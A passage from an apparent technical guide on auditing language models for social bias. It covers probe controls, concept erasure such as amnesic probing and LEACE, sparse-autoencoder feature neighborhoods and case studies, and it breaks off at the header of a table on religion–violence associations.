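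Hewitt and Liang also ran a probe on an untrained network stacked on ELMo's basic word vectors, and it got 96.3% of the real tags right. An accuracy of 97% is therefore not strong evidence here that a model has learned grammar, because nearly all of it was available from the words themselves.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either, so the task doesn't resemble natural language and is best solved by pure memorization. I think this makes selectivity a poor measure of how much grammatical information a model contains, but it can still indicate that a probe is large enough to memorize. For our auditor, the equivalent control would assign each name a fixed random group. Testing the probe on names that weren't in its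 training data would be better still.

### Learning the wrong property

Testing a probe on random labels doesn't rule out that it detects topic, dialect, author or template instead of social group. Suppose the Black authors in a set of tweets write more often about basketball. A probe trained to predict race could learn to detect basketball. It would do well on held-out tweets and fail on shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be high. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence for social groups than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests when it takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. The representation may encode only something correlated with the group.

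A probe for race can use a correlated signal, such as basketball, when the activations also contain a clean signal of race. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even if the signal for the property sits in its own dimensions and is enough for 100% accuracy. Their probe is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, the largest gap to the nearest examples on either side. If the correlated signal also separates those nearest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the probe uses it. The resulting direction mixes the two properties.

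Hai and Li ran a small test of how a correlation in the training data affects a probe's accuracy. They trained a gender probe on sentences about either professions or personality traits, and resampled the training data so that gender correlated with the sentence's topic. On balanced test data, AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. They drew only one sample at each correlation level, and the results in between were noisy, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

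The best remedy depends on the suspected confound. If a probe might recognize individual writers, all of a writer's texts should go into either the training set or the test set. He, Li and colleagues (2026) split images this way in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by person for photographs of faces and by patient for chest X-rays. Holding out whole topics tests whether a probe trained on tweets about sport and politics still works on tweets about food. Whole templates should be held out too, although Hai and Li found that a random split raised AUC by at most 0.011 in their data, where every template appeared with every group.

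Another remedy is to shuffle the labels only among texts that match on the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control shuffled the success and failure labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could similarly shuffle race labels among tweets on the same topic.

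A classifier trained on simple word counts from the same texts is also a useful baseline. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of anything in the model beyond what was already in its input. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports that a probe for verb tense scored 82.4% on a model that adds up word vectors and ignores their order. The same kind of probe scored between 80.4% and 82.9% on networks that read the sentence in sequence.

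### Why scores fall on realistic text

Most tests of bias probes use sentences that all mention a group. Hai and Li asked what happens when only some of them do. The two main quantities in their model are the signal purity α, which is the share of texts that carry a marker such as "man" or "woman", and the separation s, which is the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. In this model, marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters separated by s, and unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between them. The labels on the unmarked texts are unrelated to their content.

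The highest possible AUC follows from counting pairs. Take one random text from each group. With probability α² both are marked, and a probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one is marked, the distance is half as large, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). Otherwise neither is marked and the ranking is a coin flip. Adding these up gives

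AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula reduces to 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2. The result is 1 when every text is marked, 0.755 when 30% are, and 0.55 when 5% are.

Hai and Li tested this on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with separate probes for gender, race, religion and age. All 24 combinations of model and group reached an AUC of 1.000 on 680 fully marked sentences. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. This is a little below the predicted 0.755 because the formula describes the best possible probe, and a real one has to learn from limited data. Under the formula's assumptions, nonlinear probes can't exceed the predicted AUC, and in practice they usually did worse than linear ones.

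The perfect AUC scores of 1.000 also can't be used to rank models, because any separation s above about 4 gives an AUC over 0.997, and the measured separations ran from 8 to 40. When another language model paraphrased the sentences to sound more natural, the separations fell by 43% to 76%, but AUC stayed at 0.984 or above.

The "realistic" text in the main test was still built from templates. Unmarked sentences used words like "person" instead of "man" or "woman" and were labeled at random. These random labels made up 70% of the total, which mostly explains the fall to about 0.7. In a real corpus, the unmarked texts can also differ between groups. Hai and Li simulated this by labeling unmarked sentences about occupations with the stereotypical gender 75% of the time. AUC then stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 even when almost no sentences were marked. A score of 0.7 on real text could therefore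 come from a few clear markers or from many weak stereotypes.

The theory is most useful for interpreting a probe that finds nothing. With n held-out texts, half from each group, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is indistinguishable from chance. With 300 texts and well-separated markers, at least 5 or 6% of the texts must be marked for the best probe to have a 50% chance of detecting anything. Below that level, the auditor should report that the test was too weak, not that the model is unbiased. Cross-validation makes the scores vary more because it reuses the same texts for training and testing, so Hai and Li recommend multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4.

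### From a group to an association

A probe that tells "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" with an AUC of 1.000 shows that the activations retain which pronoun the sentence contained. Any competent language model has to track that. The result doesn't show an association, which would have to link gender to something else, such as the job.

In a variation on the same experiment, Hai and Li applied the gender probes they had trained on marked sentences to unmarked ones about 16 professions, nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated. Every profession had appeared equally often with male and female markers in the training data, so the probes couldn't have learned from the labels which jobs were stereotypically male. They still separated the two kinds of job, with AUCs from 0.688 to 0.873 depending on the model, the highest being for Qwen. This is good evidence that the association is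 encoded, although 16 professions is a small sample.

They also trained new probes directly on the unmarked sentences to predict each profession's stereotype, and the probes reached an AUC of 1.000 on every model. I would give this result much less weight. The study's cross-validation keeps sentences together only if they share both a profession and a sentence frame, so "nurse" can appear in the training data in one frame and in the test data in another. A probe could then succeed by memorizing 16 words. A control task that gave the professions random labels would show whether the probes had done this.

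### Present but not needed

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a model encodes an association, not that the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether models also encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe for tense still scored 82.2% on the simplest model, compared with 82.4% when the training data had mixed tenses. The sequence models showed similarly small differences.

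Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and again it hardly mattered whether tense was useful for the task. In another test, on artificial strings, the right answer depended only on the first letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" from the model's activations with accuracy well above chance. These models were older and smaller than current ones, but there is no obvious reason why a much larger model would discard more of the information that its task doesn't require.

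### Removing the information

If a model uses a piece of information, removing it should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a test on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, then projected out the directions the probe used. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

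Any large enough change to the activations will hurt the model's predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the input included the word to be predicted, which is why accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
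|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, there was almost no relation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a probe can find information at a layer where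 it is irrelevant to the output, though BERT may have used it in an earlier layer.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This fully restored its accuracy for the 12 part-of-speech tags. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the removal must have taken out other information too. This is expected, since it deleted 738 of 768 dimensions.

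*LEACE* (2023) offers a more precise way to remove a property. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. Any linear score then has the same average in every group. Elazar and colleagues needed so many rounds because the direction a trained probe finds is generally not the difference in means, so removing it leaves part of that difference for the next probe to find. For two groups, it is enough to remove one direction, the difference in means.

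LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the component that separates the groups, then undoes the rescaling. In symbols, with W for the rescaling, W⁺ for its inverse (or pseudoinverse), P for the projection onto the separating component and μ for the overall mean, an activation h becomes

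h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three, so those two results gave no evidence that BERT used the property. With LEACE or plain removal of the mean differences, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in all three. But the estimated effects were smaller. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's performance by 21 points with the original method, 7 with mean differences and 4 with LEACE, so much of the original drop came from damage to other information.

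### What removal misses and what it breaks

Linear removal methods can leave copies of the information behind. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on later layers. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the model had largely rebuilt the information, perhaps from nonlinear traces. Finding no effect after removal from one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, but it guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the property, and only on the data used to fit it.

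Equal means overall can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are engineers, and the reverse is true of the men. After erasure, some score might average 0.6 for female nurses, 0 for male nurses, 1.6 for female engineers and 1 for male engineers. Both genders then average 0.8, so a linear probe for gender on the whole dataset finds nothing, but women still score higher than men within each occupation. After applying LEACE to image embeddings, He and colleagues found this pattern. They proved that if a task and a sensitive attribute are correlated, no linear erasure can hide the attribute both overall and within each task label while keeping any linear signal for the task.

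The opposite problem is that removal can destroy information the model needs for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have relied on a sensitive property, because it was the same for everyone in the training data. One classifier judged the sentiment of tweets, and the sensitive property was the writer's race. They then removed race with the method from amnesic probing, using data in which race and sentiment were correlated. The classifier's accuracy fell below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor would have concluded that the classifier relied on race, but the probe had also picked up sentiment, so the removal took out both.

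Matched pairs avoid much of this because schooling and experience are the same in both groups, so they don't affect the difference in means. Erasing that difference may still remove other things the names suggest, such as class or age. It may also remove part of the association under study. Hai and Li's gender probes, trained on balanced sentences, still separated male-dominated jobs from female-dominated ones, so erasing the gender direction would probably remove some information about jobs too. If a hiring decision then changed, the auditor couldn't easily tell whether the cause was losing the applicant's gender or losing part of the job description.

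## What is a feature neighborhood?

Gender and job information would be easier to tell apart if we could split an activation into parts, such as one for the applicant's gender, one for nursing and one for the résumé's format. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to do this without labels. Each part is called a feature, and a feature's neighborhood is the set of features closest to it. Closeness can be measured by whether two features point the same way, fire on the same inputs or respond to the same concepts, and these measures often give different neighborhoods.

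### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single number in a layer's output. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor usually can't track a concept such as gender or nursing by reading one neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give a likely cause as superposition, in which the model represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

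Even a single number can hold two features. Suppose weddings push it up and taxes push it down. Few texts are about both, so a positive value nearly always means weddings and a negative one taxes. Treating the positive and negative parts separately can therefore recover both features almost perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In a text about the tax benefits of marriage, the two features partly cancel out. Because of this interference, superposition works well only if each feature is rare.

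Shi and colleagues also point out that, even without superposition, each neuron responds to several features if the features' directions are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Either way, looking for directions makes more sense than reading neurons one at a time.

### Splitting an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, one per feature. The decoder tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

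f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Training adjusts the encoder weights e_i, the directions d_i and the offsets b_i and c until ĥ is close to h across a large sample of activations, without changing the language model.

With more features than dimensions, the decoder can rebuild the same activation in many ways, so training also needs a rule that favors using few features. One option is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

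|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

where λ sets the price. The other common option, top-k, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used top-k on Pythia-70m, a very small open model. Its activations have 512 numbers, the dictionary had 8,192 features, and 64, 128 or 256 of them could be active at once.

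Take a toy activation with two numbers and a dictionary of three features: "woman" with direction (1, 0), "married" with (0, 1) and "wife" with (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a sentence about somebody's wife produces h = (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild this exactly as 3 × woman + 4 × married, or as 5 × wife. Neither version has any error, but with λ = 0.1 the first costs 0.7 and the second 0.5, so the penalty favors "wife". (It also weakens the feature a little, since a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 5.)

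If the encoder uses the same three directions with no offsets, the strengths before selection are 3, 4 and 5, and top-k with k = 1 keeps only "wife". For a text about an unmarried woman, with h = (3, 0), the strengths are 3, 0 and 1.8. The 1.8 is interference from the overlap between "woman" and "wife", and top-k removes it.

In the example, the "woman" feature is inactive in the sentence about a wife. Researchers call it absorption when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one does. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using features for the first letters of words. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. An auditor who studied only the "woman" feature could miss much of what the model associates with wives, mothers and nurses.

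Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each word position. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An association could be present in the remaining variance, up to 35%, without showing up in any feature. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features were not just copies of single neurons.

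### Where the labels come from

Training gives each feature a direction but no label, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most to find out what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly. For one feature, nearly all of these texts referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers named the feature after the bridge.

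People can't label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it what distinguishes the first ten. They sample the activating phrases at random, so their labels depend less on extreme cases.

Cunningham and colleagues test the labels too. They give a language model only the label, have it predict how strongly the feature will fire on other texts, and score the label by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest, so a label can sound reasonable without helping to predict how strongly its feature fires.

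A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly describes its weak activations less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. This matters more for the many features that Templeton and colleagues found for racism, sexism and slurs. The texts that activate these features most strongly are often openly hateful, but weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. If such a feature fired weakly on Lakisha's application, an auditor would need to read other texts that activate it equally weakly, because the label describes something much more extreme.

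A label can also make a model's knowledge of a topic look like prejudice. One feature in the largest dictionary fires on text about gender gaps in professions, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones by about ten to one. The feature's existence doesn't show that the model treats male and female nurses differently, though someone could reasonably call it a gender bias feature.

### Neighbors by direction

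The simplest way to define a neighborhood is by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues explored several such neighborhoods. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. An immunology feature had separate clusters nearby for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and techniques such as vaccination. A feature for inner conflict had one region nearby about trade-offs and legal conflict, and another about reluctance and guilt.

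An auditor could start from a feature for immigrants in the same way and check whether features for crime lie nearby. This closeness might affect the model's behavior because later layers read activations largely through dot products, so a layer that reads the crime direction will also pick up part of the immigrant feature if the two overlap. With a cosine of 0.4, an immigrant feature at strength 10 would contribute as much along the crime direction as a crime feature at strength 4. However, the model may filter out this interference, as the top-k rule did in the toy example.

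Features can also be close for reasons unrelated to bias. The immunology neighborhood includes features for legal and social immunity, which are well apart from the medical clusters and are probably there because of the shared word "immunity". Similarly, features for immigrants and for crime could be close because both topics are common in news reports, even if the model links immigrants to crime no more than it links police officers or judges to crime.

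*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured how close each feature's nearest neighbor was in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Neighbors were much closer than random directions would be, and in some dictionaries between 10 and 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Almost any neighborhood would therefore look meaningful when compared with random directions. It is more useful to compare groups with each other, for example by testing whether a crime feature lies closer to a feature for immigrants than to features for tourists, students or other groups of people.

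The neighborhood also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude. It split into two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34-million dictionary, all close to the original in direction, a pattern called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate ones for periods, commas and question marks, so that no feature in the dictionary represents punctuation in general. It also cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. Most of the others are narrower versions of old features.

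Feature splitting makes the number of neighbors depend on the size of the dictionary. If a small dictionary has one crime feature near "immigrant" and a large dictionary for the same model has eleven, the higher count doesn't mean the model is more prejudiced. The extra features are still useful because they could show that the link is with visa fraud, for example, and not with violence.

Some larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. A group of earthquake features near San Francisco appears only in the two larger dictionaries. Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features before it includes one for a concept that appears once in a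 billion words or word pieces. Small ethnic groups and uncommon names may well have no features of their own. An empty neighborhood for such a group is not evidence that the model has no associations with it, because the model could still represent the group through a combination of broader features.

Features with close neighbors do seem more reliable in that they are less likely to be accidents of a single training run. Lim and colleagues retrained the same SAE from different random starting points and found that these features returned more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. A feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors predicted with an AUC of 0.816 whether it would return, compared with 0.610 for its firing frequency.

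### Neighbors by firing

Features can also be neighbors because they fire on the same inputs, which gives a very different neighborhood from direction. Lim and colleagues compared each feature's activity with that of its nearest neighbor by direction, and the median correlation was at most 0.03. The sparsity rule helps explain this. If two features point almost the same way, using both on one input is mostly redundant, just as "wife" made "woman" unnecessary in the toy example.

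An SAE's decoder determines the direction of a feature, and its encoder determines when the feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE can learn the correct direction for a feature that almost never makes it into the top k. Such a feature has a good neighborhood when judged by direction, but it plays almost no part in how the SAE describes real text.

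Jiang and colleagues looked for features that fire in the same documents, using an SAE with 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often features i and j occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

The score runs from −1 for features that never fire together, through 0 for independent features, to 1 for features that only fire together. Suppose one feature fires in 100 of 5,000 comments and another fires in 50. By chance, they would fire together in about one comment. If they fire together in 25, the score is about 0.61.

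Most high-scoring pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", are uninteresting, so the researchers kept only those whose labels have dissimilar meanings. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language fired together with features for race, gender and religion. A language model checked the broader patterns against the comments and confirmed most of them. However, the filter would also remove a harmful link between two features with similar labels, such as "Islam" and "Islamist terrorism". The published dictionary may also lack some relevant features. About 4,000 have no label, possibly because the company that trained it removed many harmful ones.

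As with the Reddit sentences in CEAT, these pairs may reflect what the commenters wrote rather than an association in Llama. To test for an association in Llama, an auditor would need neutral texts that mention only the group. If the offensive-language feature still fired more for some groups, the link would have to come from the model or the SAE.

Some related features hardly ever fire together. An SAE may cover a concept with a range of values, such as temperature or the days of the week, by giving each part of the range its own feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared five ways of grouping such features in Llama-3.1-8B. They took three features each for colors, days and temperature, and checked whether each method grouped them correctly. Decoder cosine and the plain correlation between firing strengths both failed. The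 two best methods were the probability that one feature fires given that another does, and an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or separately after accounting for all the others.

A test on nine features is small, but Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising method on a dictionary without specifying which features belonged together. The method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. This suggests that an auditor interested in politics should look for features that exclude each other as well as features that fire together. A text is rarely far left and far right at once, so features for the two positions could belong to the same scale without ever firing on the same input.

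### A model trained on 37 novels

A third way to define a neighborhood is through concepts that the researcher chooses. Two features are neighbors if they respond to the same concept, and two concepts are linked if some features respond to both. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, used this method on a model whose training data they knew completely, which is almost never possible with commercial models. (They have also used features to look for links between religion and violence.)

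They trained a small language model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot, about 7.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 8 layers, with 896 numbers in each activation. Its text reads like prose of that period, but long passages make little sense. They then trained one SAE per layer, each with 2,688 to 4,480 features, of which the top 50 are active at a time.

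To find out what the features responded to, they wrote 665 short prompts and labeled each with one or more of eleven concepts: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. "The girl" is labeled female, and "His wife" is labeled female, male and marriage. They kept features that reached a minimum strength and fired on between 5 and 150 prompts. That left 523 of 29,568 features, or under 2%. The number per layer rose from 4 in the first to 147 in the seventh.

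They used three measures. The first is how much more often a feature fires when the concept is present:

ΔP = P(fires | concept) − P(fires | no concept)

If a feature fires on 60 of 100 marriage prompts and 50 of the other 565, its ΔP for marriage is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. They ignored any concept whose ΔP was zero or negative.

Average precision (AP) measures how well a feature ranks prompts with a concept above the others. The prompts are ranked by how strongly the feature fires on them. Each prompt with the concept then gets a score, which is the share of prompts up to and including it that have the concept. AP is the average of these scores. If three prompts have the concept and they rank first, second and fifth, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. The concept with the highest AP becomes the feature's primary concept, and the next becomes its secondary concept if its AP is high enough.

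Polarity measures how far the primary concept is ahead of the secondary one:

polarity = (AP of primary − AP of secondary) / AP of primary

The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The clearest feature, in layer 6, detects "male" with an AP of 0.74 and has no secondary concept, so its polarity is 1. The table combines results across layers for the most common primary concepts.

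| Primary concept | Features | Mean AP | Mean polarity | Features with no secondary concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 121 | 0.304 | 0.265 | 10 |
| Marriage | 80 | 0.274 | 0.283 | 7 |
| Society | 77 | 0.309 | 0.293 | 2 |
| Family | 77 | 0.274 | 0.138 | – |
| Male | 74 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 6 |
| Wealth | 22 | 0.216 | 0.112 | – |

Mahran and Simbeck drew a network for each layer, linking two concepts wherever features responded to both. Layer 1 had only a few links, all around "female". By layer 4, female, male, family and marriage formed a cluster, with some links to wealth, scandal and society. In layer 8, marriage connected this cluster to society and wealth, while the link between love and marriage stayed weak. The researchers think this reflects the novels, which often treat marriage as an economic arrangement.

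They also describe "female" as a hub that links to nearly every major concept, and "male" as more self-contained. Six of the seven most precise features do detect "male". But a simpler explanation for the hub is that "female" has more features. In the table, about 92% of the features for each gender have a secondary concept, so the gender with more features has more links. The women's perspective of the novels could partly explain why the model has more features for women.

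The features have low precision, with a mean AP between 0.22 and 0.27 in every layer. Sorting the prompts at random would give an AP roughly equal to the share of prompts with the concept, which would average 0.18 if each prompt had two labels. The typical feature may therefore be only slightly better than chance. Choosing the best of eleven concepts as the primary one also raises its AP, even for a feature with no real preference. The study does not repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, which would measure this increase. The prompts also differ from the data used to train the SAEs, which excluded sentences of fewer than five words.

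Because Mahran and Simbeck chose both the concepts and the prompts by hand, some of the links could come from the labels. A feature that fires only on "wife" would count as a link between female and marriage, but that link is part of the word's meaning. Features for "mother" and "daughter" would link female and family in the same way. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts, and that concepts such as religion or politics might have revealed other patterns. One could check the links directly by counting how often the concepts occur together in the novels and comparing the counts with the network.

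The study didn't ablate or steer any features, so even the strongest links show only that the model encodes an association. It is most useful as a demonstration of the method on known data.

### Identities and topics in image captions

The same idea works with far more concepts. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web that developers have used to train image models. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in the images, label their apparent gender and race, and write a new description of each person. They turned about 200 million of these descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model and trained 24 SAEs on the vectors.

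They wanted to know which of 2,392 topics go with which of 14 groups, such as Black women or East Asian men. For each feature, they counted how often it fired on descriptions of each group. They then found the five topic names whose vectors were closest to the feature's decoder direction. Adding up over all features F_j gives the probability that group i and topic t go together:

P(i, t) = Σ_j P(i | F_j) P(t | F_j) P(F_j)

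The score is the pointwise mutual information of group i and topic t, log[P(i, t) / (P(i) P(t))]. It is zero if the two are unrelated and log 3, or about 1.1, if they occur together three times as often as they would by chance. The published scores are sums over 20 ways of grouping similar topics, so they are good for ranking topics but don't convert into such ratios.

Middle Eastern men were associated with Islam, weapons and the military, and Black men with basketball, football, and assault and injury. The topics for Black women included poverty and hunger. White women were associated with pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants, and white men with aging, hockey and management. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the topics for white people are more generic because they are the default in the dataset.

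Some of the links are artifacts. "Java (programming language)" ranks high for Southeast Asian women because of the island of Java, and the researchers left it out of their summary. They couldn't explain "volcanic eruption" for Black women. They also list "sports/gymnastics" among the main themes for Black women, but the topics behind it include curling, the hoop and the rings. Since the descriptions are mostly about people's appearance, curly hair, hoop earrings and finger rings seem a more likely source. The method allows such mistakes because it checks only whether a topic's name lies close to the feature, not whether a description is about that topic.

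Some of the cultural links also come from the labels themselves. To train their race classifier, the researchers first searched for images whose captions contained country names and related terms. This could help explain any association between the people it labels South Asian and Bollywood or cricket.

The SAEs describe associations in the dataset's captions, not the workings of a model trained on them. In a separate part of the study, the researchers took many words, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of matching single-gender images that showed women. These shares predicted 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias in two kinds of image model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because the data contained too few examples.

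### Finding links that nobody listed

Auditors can use neighborhoods to find possible links that they hadn't thought to put on a word list or label for a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery, even if simpler methods often work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Most hiring audits vary the applicant's race or gender, but a search through the features could reveal that a model also responds to signs of religion, a regional dialect or a gap in employment.

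Some evidence suggests that such searches work. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts contained unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, or baseball rules explained in slang. The search for features that fire together found these combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Bhalla and colleagues' grouping method found a set of features in Llama-3.1-8B for measurement error and uncertainty in science, which nobody had been looking for.

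The type of neighborhood determines which associations a search can find. A neighborhood based on direction or firing can include any feature in the dictionary, but one based on shared concepts is limited to the concepts on the researcher's list. *GPT and Prejudice* used eleven concepts, and illness was not one of them, so it could not have found a link between women and illness.

Once the auditor has found a candidate, they can test it without the SAE, for example by building matched pairs that differ only in the employment gap. Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable features are therefore less harmful here than in a detector, because the later test can catch the mistake. The test is essential because a dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 2.1 billion feature pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million would occur about 2,000 times. The auditor has to test each candidate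 on texts that were not used to find it.

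## When is a feature neighborhood an artifact?

Testing a candidate link on new texts guards against coincidence, but not against errors that recur in every test, such as a skewed word list or a quirk of the feature dictionary. These errors produce artifacts, which are apparent associations that come from the measurement method rather than the model.

### Religion and violence in five models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) looked for links between religions and violence in GPT-2 small, three versions of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, all with at most 9 billion parameters. They wrote short prompts such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", using 13 terms each for Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism and 12 for Judaism. Another 12 prompts used violent terms such as "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre". They sent every prompt to Neuronpedia, a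 public website that hosts SAEs, and saved the 20 features that fired most strongly.

For each religion, they pooled the features from all its prompts and counted how many were also in the pool for violence. So this is a neighborhood based on firing, not on direction. Their Violence Association Index compares each count with the average for the same model:

index = 100 × (features shared with violence) / (mean of this number over the five religions)

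In Gemma-2-2B, the mean is 38.4 and Islam has 45 shared features, so Islam scores 100 × 45/38.4 = 117. The table gives the counts for all five models.

| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Mean | Index for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
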